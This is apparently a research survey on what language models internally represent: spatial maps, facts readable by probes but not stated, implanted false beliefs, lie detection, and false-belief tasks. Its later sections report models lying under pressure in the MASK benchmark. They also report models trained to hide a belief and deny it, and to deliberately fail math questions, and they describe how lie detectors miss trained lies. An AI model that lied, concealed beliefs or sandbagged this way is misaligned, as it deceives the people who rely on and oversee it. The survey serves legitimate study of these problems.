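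Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar effect of training data in small grids of named places. By its eighth layer, their model trained on random walks had built a position signal that no longer depended on the record of past directions. The model could still complete loops perfectly when they erased that record from the eighth layer onward. Models trained to find shortest paths kept relying on the record throughout. In its last layers, the random-walk model also grouped places by the moves they allowed, as the taxi model does.

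Among networks with good maps, better routes are weaker evidence of a better map. Teoh and colleagues trained a network to predict its own next activation as well as the next token. The map rebuilt from its routes had fewer false streets, which they took as evidence of a better internal map. Beckmann and colleagues' measurements partly support this, because the probes read streets more accurately in that network. But its internal location was also wrong less often. A wrong intersection was strongest on 0.24% of its steps, compared with 0.56% for the other small network and 1.52% for the large one. The large network's map is similar in quality to those of the small networks, but it navigates worse, perhaps because it trained on the data for one pass instead of six.

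Researchers still use these tests to judge internal maps. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) interprets higher compression and detour scores as signs of a more coherent world model. A high compression score can also mislead, because two routes can pass the test by leading to the same wrong continuations. After 200 training steps, the small network that Beckmann and colleagues followed scored 0.404, although 1.8% of its routes were legal.

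### Having a map and using it

Even with a good map and a clear position, the network needs the direction of its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found what they call a goal compass, a plane in the activations where the angle gives that direction. When they deleted it, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the network reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away only 23% of the time, down from 94%. Deleting a random plane made no difference. Someone who saw only the failed journeys might again have concluded that the map was bad.

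*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models use the maps they form while reading a prompt. The paper calls a representation inert for a task if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the model's response.

As in the grid experiment in the section on word meanings, they showed four open models long sequences of words in which each word was next to the previous one on a grid or a line, and the activations came to reflect the layout. The models reliably continued the sequence with a neighboring word when it was the start of their own reply, but did much worse when it was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply. The layout was equally readable from the activations in both cases.

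A second task depended more directly on the layout. After the sequence, the prompt showed up to ten examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and then gave a new word for the model to apply it to. The open models reached only about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid, and did worse in many other settings. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the failures.

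Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert, but they did not edit the activations to test this. They found that the same words reflected the layout less accurately in the examples of the rule than in the original sequence. The information may therefore have been missing where the task required it, rather than present but unused. In the earlier grid experiment, steering along the layout changed another model's next-word predictions, so a representation of this kind can guide one task and still be unavailable for another.

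The 2025 commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words were on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no errors when the prompt explicitly described the grid. Lepori and colleagues had no access to the models' activations, so they asked the models to describe the structure behind a sequence. The answers usually mentioned a grid of the right size. A model can give that answer without representing where each word belongs, so these answers don't show whether the models lacked a full map or had one but failed to use it.

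## Facts a model encodes but does not state

If a model names the wrong company as the maker of a bus, its weights may lack the fact, or they may encode it and the model may fail to produce it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that the right answer is often among a model's high-probability candidates even when its reply is wrong or "unsure". A single wrong reply is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing. It is harder to tell whether the activations encode facts that don't appear even in the output probabilities.

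### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, devised a measure that applies to outputs and activations alike. It needs a scoring method that gives every candidate answer a number. For one question, the model's knowledge according to that method is

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

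Suppose the question is where the Empire State Building is. "New York City" and "NYC" are right, and "Boston", "Chicago" and "Philadelphia" are wrong, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If "New York City" scores above all three wrong answers but "NYC" scores below only "Boston", the method ranks five pairs correctly, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. Knowledge is perfect when K = 1.

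External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability of generating the answer, with or without an adjustment for length. Another, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "correct" when it is shown the question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's hidden states as it processes the question and the answer. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when its internal score has a clearly higher average K than any external score.

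In one reported example, Gemma-2-9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
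| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Only the probe ranks every pair correctly. Its score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and even "Volvo Buses" scores below 0.5, so the probe would reject all six answers if it were used as an ordinary true-or-false classifier. A perfect K shows that the order is right, but it does not show that anything in the model marks the answer as true.

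### The gap in three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. The researchers chose these kinds of question because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. For each question, they collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples. For the 64% of questions where the model hadn't produced the correct answer, they added it from their dataset. A larger model from another family marked each answer right or wrong, and its marks matched human judgments over 99% of the time.

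The probe had a higher K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models could often recognize an answer they were unlikely to write.

In 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet in 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though that answer appeared in none of the samples. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. This is unlikely to be luck, since the questions about spouses had over 200 different candidates on average. The model could still produce these answers, however, because 1,000 samples will miss an answer with a probability of one in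 a thousand 37% of the time.

The probe also made many mistakes. Choosing the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2%, for the default answers, to 23.7%. Choosing a right answer whenever the samples included one would have raised it to 44.3%. So for about a fifth of the questions, the model produced a right answer at least once, but the probe scored a wrong one higher. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those right answers were guesses.

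### What the probe could have learned from its labels

A probe trained on labeled answers might learn the facts itself, much as the carry probe computed the carry. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions that were not in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody asked about in training was an answer in the test, and that nobody asked about in the test was an answer in training. A linear classifier can't work out who married whom from a list of other couples. Training on half as many questions gave almost the same performance, which also suggests that the probe wasn't learning the facts from its training questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis defended their emphasis probe on similar grounds.

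In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) estimated economic statistics such as county unemployment from language models' hidden states. A linear regression on those states was more accurate than the models' written answers, and it was still more accurate when it had labels only for other statistics. The comparison was with written answers, so the models' output probabilities might have contained some of the same information.

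The pairwise measure also removes a shortcut that inflates many other results. A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly by detecting easy questions, but this doesn't help with K, which only compares answers to the same question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shortcut is powerful. It tested how well activations for the question alone predict a model's correctness, and another model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. A model's own activations had a consistent advantage, of about 5%, only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and they had no advantage in mathematics.

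The wording of the answers is harder to rule out as a cue. The right answers in the probe's training set all matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely. The answers that the researchers added to the test by hand also had the dataset's wording, so the probe may have learned to favor tidy, standard names. Testing a probe on the answers without the questions would show how much this matters. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A direction computed from the answers alone recovered 96% of the accuracy of one that also used the questions. The effect should be smaller for spouses and record labels, where a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

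### Better ways to read the outputs

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of 1,200 proposed conclusions to logic problems, half of them invalid, and it answered YES to all of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, where 0.5 is chance. The difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO reached 0.887 on the same measure. This difference favored YES for every conclusion, but raising the cutoff for a YES answer increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output scores was 0.008, down from 0.076.

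A misplaced cutoff can't explain the 40% gap, though. Moving the cutoff doesn't change the order of any two answers, so K stays the same. Gekhman and colleagues also computed P(True) from the model's scores for two answer tokens, which ranks candidate answers the same way as the difference between those scores. They had in effect included the comparison that Villuri and colleagues call for, and still found a gap. The results may differ because Gekhman and colleagues' questions tested memory for obscure facts rather than logic.

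Armstrong and colleagues pose a more serious challenge because they compared hidden states with a stronger external score, the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters of a multiple-choice question. They tested 12 models on three knowledge benchmarks. The letter probabilities were more accurate than a difference-in-means direction in the hidden states for all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. But the same direction was more accurate than the probability of the answer's text in 34 of the 36. So whether the hidden states seem to hold more than the outputs depends heavily on how the researcher reads the outputs.

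The definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores. One of them, P(True), judges one candidate at a time, and a prompt that listed the candidates together might have narrowed the gap. They also used one wording per question and say that they did not optimize their prompts. On the other hand, Armstrong and colleagues estimated their direction from only 50 labeled questions, though with 200 the outputs still led by 8.2 to 12.8 points.

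Other comparisons fall between these results. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters picked the right option more often than the models did. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to output-based signals improved the detection of wrong multiple-choice answers by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1.

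### Facts that reasoning recovers

No one appears to have repeated the pairwise measurement on newer or reasoning models, so it is unknown whether the 40% gap persists. However, there is good evidence that 2025's leading commercial models also failed to state many facts they had stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) showed this by prompting alone, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

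In this study, a fact counts as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the text that originally preceded it. For example, a model might complete a passage about Oasis with the name of the club where the band played its first gig. A fact counts as known only if the model usually answers four separate questions about it correctly. Two ask for the club, and the other two ask which band played its first gig there.

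GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. Part of this difference comes from the definitions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would pass at least one of the two encoding tests 99% of the time, but all four knowledge tests only 66% of the time. The definitions alone don't explain why some facts were much harder to recall than others. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of those from rarely visited pages and 84.6% of those from popular pages.

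When allowed to reason before answering, models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled. They recovered far fewer of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked why reasoning helps with questions that don't need step-by-step reasoning. They tested Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, using the four relations from the *Inside-Out* study and a set of harder questions. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to give a correct answer at least once in 100 samples. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the four relations still rose from 45.7% to 55.4%, so extra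 computation helps even when the text adds no information. Recalling related facts also helps. The model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it had listed the earlier ones.

These experiments used no probe, so they don't show that reasoning recovers the same facts a probe would find. Villuri and colleagues made that comparison for their logic problems. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model reasoned at length, its accuracy rose to 90.2%, about the same as the 89.8% achieved by a probe on its activations without reasoning. But reasoning adds computation, so it may produce a verdict the model hadn't already encoded. Default settings may also understate what reasoning can recover. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reasoning models don't reason as well as they can when recalling facts unless they are prompted or trained to.

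### Whether a readable fact is a known one

*Beyond Questions* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of what a language model knows, and adopts a behavioral one. The best argument for counting what the probe reads as knowledge is that if the question doesn't contain a spouse's name and the probe has never seen the couple, a reliable ranking must draw on the model's weights. Gekhman and colleagues compare the result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and we usually say that a person in that state knows the word.

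The comparison is imperfect because a person who can't recall a name usually recognizes it when someone else says it. P(True) tests for similar recognition by asking the model whether an answer is correct, but it ranked the answers less well than the probe did. The probe therefore picked up information that the model didn't apply even when asked about the answer directly.

The probe may also be computing something that the model itself does not compute. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a model must encode whether it will refuse a question, because refusing is its own decision, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world. In the paper's tests, hidden states improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about three points, which was within the noise.

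Interventions in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) support a similar view. The researchers corrupted activations at different layers and found that the components needed for correct recall were also needed for errors based on familiar associations. They concluded that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Answering "BMW" for the B58 is an error of this kind. The probe ranked the answers correctly in that case, but one example can't show how often it would do so for similar errors.

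The *Inside-Out* study makes a good case that three models' weights held facts that neither their answers nor three ways of scoring their outputs revealed. It doesn't show that the models represented those facts in the stricter sense, which requires a network to use the information, because Gekhman and colleagues did not change the activations. One test would be to steer along the probe's direction while asking a model whether a proposed answer is correct. If its verdicts changed as predicted, and random directions of the same strength had no such effect, the model would at least be able to use what the probe reads.

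## Implanted beliefs and lies: what a model says and what it holds true

A model might encode a claim without believing it, just as a person can remember a rumor without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief as, roughly, the attitude we have when we take something to be the case. Philosophers disagree about what this attitude involves, and how much prompts can show about a model's beliefs depends on the answer.

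### Belief as a pattern of behavior

On dispositional accounts, believing a claim means being disposed to behave, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which a believer tends to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. Someone who wants a good cake and believes that cakes bake at 450 °F will set the oven to that temperature. On this account, a model believes a claim if, in enough situations, it answers and acts as if the claim is true, so prompts test the belief directly.

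Similarly, interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system if they can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether they could predict a model's actions in this way from a single number. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: chronic kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case. In three, they asked how likely something was, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out.

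Their statistical model assigns each case a hidden degree of belief z, between 0 and 1. The probability p that the language model decides to act depends only on z:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b log(z / (1 − z))

The numbers a and b are fixed for each prompt, and b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from a model's answers to some prompts and used it to predict the answers to others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best of these models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

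Some prompts presented the same decision in different words. If an event has probability z, a bet that wins two points if it happens and loses one if it doesn't has an expected value of 2z − (1 − z) = 3z − 1, so the bet is worth taking when z is above 1/3. A model should therefore make the same choices whether it is offered this bet or told to act if the probability is above one third. The strongest models nearly did, but weaker ones often took the bet only at a higher probability. The weaker models' answers still rose and fell with z, so an answer that contradicts a stated probability doesn't prove that a model has no belief.

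Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Conditions on what is inside

Many philosophers would want more than good predictions before attributing belief. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) describes representationalism as probably the dominant view. On this view, a believer must have an internal representation that plays the right role. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that nearly every theory explains belief through some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They found strong evidence that language models have the representations, but inconclusive evidence that the models' dispositions are stable enough. Smolin and Wilder's results make stable dispositions more plausible in newer models, though only for single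 decisions.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that behavior alone can reveal a model's beliefs. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and edit a model's activations far more easily than a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth and propose four conditions it should meet, each a matter of degree.

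| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is usually right about things we would expect the model to know. |
| Coherence | It gives consistent results for negations, rephrasings and combinations of sentences. |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects. |
| Use | The model relies on it, as a belief, when computing its output. |

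Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it. For example, they could push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, then ask the model what to take on a rainy walk. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) add a condition for belief that no such experiment can test. A state can carry information without being a belief, as tracks in the snow carry information about passing animals. They argue that a state is a belief only if being false makes it defective, which isn't the case for an act of imagination. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states aren't defective as long as they help predict the text, even when the text is false. On this view, such a model has no beliefs,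 but further training that rewards truthful answers can give it some.

Herrmann and Levinstein answer a related objection by arguing that a system can track truth as a means to another goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we track truth in some areas. This explains why a text predictor might represent truth, but Hofweber and colleagues could accept it and still say that truth isn't the standard for judging the predictor's states. That dispute is about what the states are for, which neither prompts nor probes can measure.

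### Probes that failed on "not"

Most truth probes work like the linear probe described in the first section, which learns from sentences labeled true or false. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used this method to detect what a model believed, and their probes were highly accurate on their own test sentences. Those sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained "not".

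In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that such probes failed on negated sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes may have been detecting whether the subject and the rest of the sentence usually go together, which adding "not" doesn't change.

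Burns and colleagues developed another early method, which used no truth labels and searched for a direction along which a sentence and its negation received consistent scores. Herrmann and Levinstein showed that this method was also fragile, and argued that too many properties meet the consistency requirement. For example, "most Westerners believe this" is roughly as consistent as "this is true", and so is "this is true in a certain imaginary world". Requiring accuracy as well helps only partly, because researchers can label only settled facts, on which popular opinion and truth mostly agree.

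Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth could differ between positive and negated statements about the same cities. A model might therefore represent truth in several ways, so that no single probe could read it in every case.

### Baking a cake at 450 °F

Researchers can test these ideas by giving a model a false belief and checking how far it goes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible recent events, while others were absurd, such as a law of gravity based on the inverse cube of distance. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers compared three methods:

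- Prompting. Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- Direct editing. An algorithm called AlphaEdit changed the weights that link a subject to a fact, for example replacing 350 °F with 450 °F.
- Document training. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic articles, textbooks and other documents in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

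They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For the cake fact, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. They also challenged the fact in three ways. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

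| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect tasks | Usually used the false fact | Rarely used it | Usually used it |
| Challenges | Often dropped it | Often dropped it | Usually kept it |
| Ordinary truth probe | Usually read it as true | Weak results | Usually read it as true |
| Stricter probe | Detected it as false | Detected it as false | Missed only the most plausible facts |

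Prompting and document training both worked less well for the most absurd facts.

On the indirect tasks alone, the prompted model appears to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F. The challenges, which required only more prompts, cast doubt on this. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when told to scrutinize its reasoning. The prompted models behaved similarly, which suggests that they were also going along with the prompt.

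Telling a model to ignore what it was taught is the least convincing of the challenges, because that is itself an instruction, and a prompted model may follow it over the earlier one. The debate is better evidence because the second model offered arguments and contradictions, and prompted models often gave up the false fact there too. Models trained on documents often argued back, citing details from them.

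Longer reasoning rarely led a trained model to abandon an implanted belief. For example, Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F but still settled on 450 °F. Some beliefs, however, depended on the task. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text about it. On a dispositional account, this model only partly believes the law, because it has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others.

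### What the probes added

The ordinary truth probe did worse than the challenges at exposing prompted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained it on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, and checked that it also worked on other simple statements. For most prompted facts, it classified the false version as true and the real fact as false. A researcher relying on this probe would have concluded that the prompt had changed the model's beliefs. The probe may have been detecting whether a statement was true according to the prompt, which is close to the "imaginary world" property in Herrmann and Levinstein's argument.

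The stricter probe had to separate implanted falsehoods from real facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. For each of these 60 topics, they trained a linear probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. When the falsehoods were implanted through document training, it missed all the false events set after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five set before.

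A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the implanted fact. The researchers found that the stricter probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting a trace of how the model learned the fact. The researchers implanted true facts to guard against this, but that control can't rule it out. Probing also doesn't test whether the difference affects the model's answers.

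For the cake fact and others like it, indirect tasks combined with challenges gave a clearer result than either probe. They showed that prompting usually produced a shallow belief and document training a deeper one. The stricter probe's results are a reason to be cautious about the trained beliefs that survived.

### Beliefs about itself

In document training, the text states the false fact openly, but training can also instill a belief that the text hardly mentions. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of the training data expressed one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, but rarely named it.

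The researchers then asked the models to choose among replies in new situations, including ones about coping, memory and the causes of events. The share of choices matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from 16.7%. A general shift toward negative or positive language explained only part of the change.

Training models on reactions that expressed being incapable also made them withhold knowledge. On questions they could answer correctly, they responded with "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models trained on reactions that expressed being capable.

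Wu and colleagues intervened on activations and found that adding a single direction to a model without this training reproduced part of the shift in its choices. This is stronger evidence for an internal state than behavior alone, but a direction that pushes a model toward certain replies need not meet Hofweber and colleagues' conditions for belief.

### Finding lies with two prompts

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and wants the listener to accept it. So to measure lying, researchers need to know what a model believes as well as what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) obtains both by prompting.

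Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples has a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie. In one, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a security incident, and the president asks whether the documents are still secure. The researchers also ask about the same fact neutrally three times, in separate conversations, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Consistent neutral answers count as the model's belief, and a contradictory answer under pressure counts as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree, the model has no belief about the fact and can't lie about it.

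This method separates dishonesty from ignorance. A model is inaccurate if it gives the wrong poverty rate when asked neutrally, and it is lying if it gives the right rate when asked neutrally but a wrong one in a press release. Among the models Ren and colleagues highlighted, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest.

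As a check, the researchers later asked GPT-4o, in a prompt meant to remove the pressure, whether the answers it had given under pressure were true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. This supports the claim that GPT-4o could tell that its statements were false. It doesn't show that GPT-4o meant to mislead anyone, since an actor would also admit after a play that the lines were untrue.

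### When the liar is a character

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the secret service prompt. The model told the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was guarding a real facility. They think it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone.

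They also asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most models found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher. The questions may have drawn the models' attention to the artificial setting, so the answers don't prove that the models had noticed it while answering the president.

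A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise without strong evidence or manipulative prompts. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, the instruction "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made Gemini give its real identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its false statements weren't lies.

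That conclusion fits the standard Slocum and colleagues used, since the belief survived a challenge. But a model that lies consistently will also give the same answer to further questions in the same conversation, so persistence can't show whether a belief is sincere. To tell the difference, researchers have to infer what the model believes from other conversations, as MASK does, and assume that it believes the same thing in this one.

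Smolin and Wilder's work gives a reason to doubt that assumption. They had two models reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. On uncertain questions, two conversations with the same model can therefore involve different beliefs. MASK reduces this problem by requiring consistent neutral answers, but those answers don't show what the model believes once it is playing a character.

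### Models trained to hide a belief

A better test would use models whose hidden beliefs researchers have already confirmed. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built such a test at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Did you lie?*. They first surveyed seven existing families of models trained to conceal something and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were supposed to hide. A model trained to deny a fact may have come to believe the denial or learned to give it automatically.

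Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models that reason in writing before they reply. One type assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it uses the feminine form "allée". When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then denies it in its reply. Other types favor themselves over rival models or deliberately fail math questions in English.

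The researchers checked the beliefs by removing training examples whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of them, and by testing some of the models on new tasks. Models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of new situations when built on one base model and 78% when built on the other. These tests resemble the indirect tasks for the cake fact and are the best evidence that the beliefs went beyond a memorized denial.

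The researchers then compared four lie detectors. One was a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which judged each conversation from the written reasoning and reply. The table shows the other three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
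|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Yes-or-no probabilities on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. On trained lies, only the judge remained strong, with a median score of 0.82.

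Part of the drop comes from misplaced cutoffs, as with the logic problems in the previous section. The researchers had set the probes' cutoffs to flag 1% of ordinary replies. On trained lies, the Apollo probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer 75% of the time, so a better cutoff would have raised its accuracy above 0.52. But it did so 91% of the time on prompted lies, so the scores themselves were also less informative on trained lies.

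Training isn't the only cause of the poor results either. When Cooney and colleagues produced the same behavior about gender with a system prompt instead of training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 there, so its lower score on trained lies probably reflects the training. Cutoffs had affected earlier results too. The original study of the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the code set the cutoff, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

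The judge's score shows that a model's written output can reveal a lie that activation probes miss. But the test favored the judge, because the researchers had selected for beliefs visible in the model's reasoning, which the judge read. A model that kept its belief out of its reasoning would be much harder for the judge to catch.

Cooney and colleagues recognize that the problem is partly circular, because confirming a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Any test with confirmed beliefs can therefore include only lies that some method can expose. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They find it more plausible that detectors could help as one of several tools for auditing a model, where a signal that tends to accompany lying would still be useful.

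## False-belief stories: right answers and how they are computed

Researchers have also tested whether language models can keep track of what someone else believes. In one story, John puts his cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. Where will John look for the cat when he comes back? The right answer is the basket, because John doesn't know that Mark moved the cat.

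Psychologists call this a false-belief task and use it to test children for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. John's belief has to be false because, if he had watched the move, a child could answer correctly just by saying where the cat is. Children develop theory of mind between about four and six, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026).

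When a language model answers "the basket", it is tempting to infer that it represents John's belief separately from the cat's real location.

### GPT-4 and the transparent bag

The dispute over this inference began in February 2023 with the first version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). It reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-olds and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

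In one of the stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" 99% of the time, which is right. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the story so that the bag was transparent plastic. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The figure was 98% in a version where Sam couldn't read, and 87% in one where she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself.

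The failures depended on the wording of the question. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" 58% of the time. Ullman first reported a failure on this prompt too, then traced it to an accidental double space in the story.

Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplication problems correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply.

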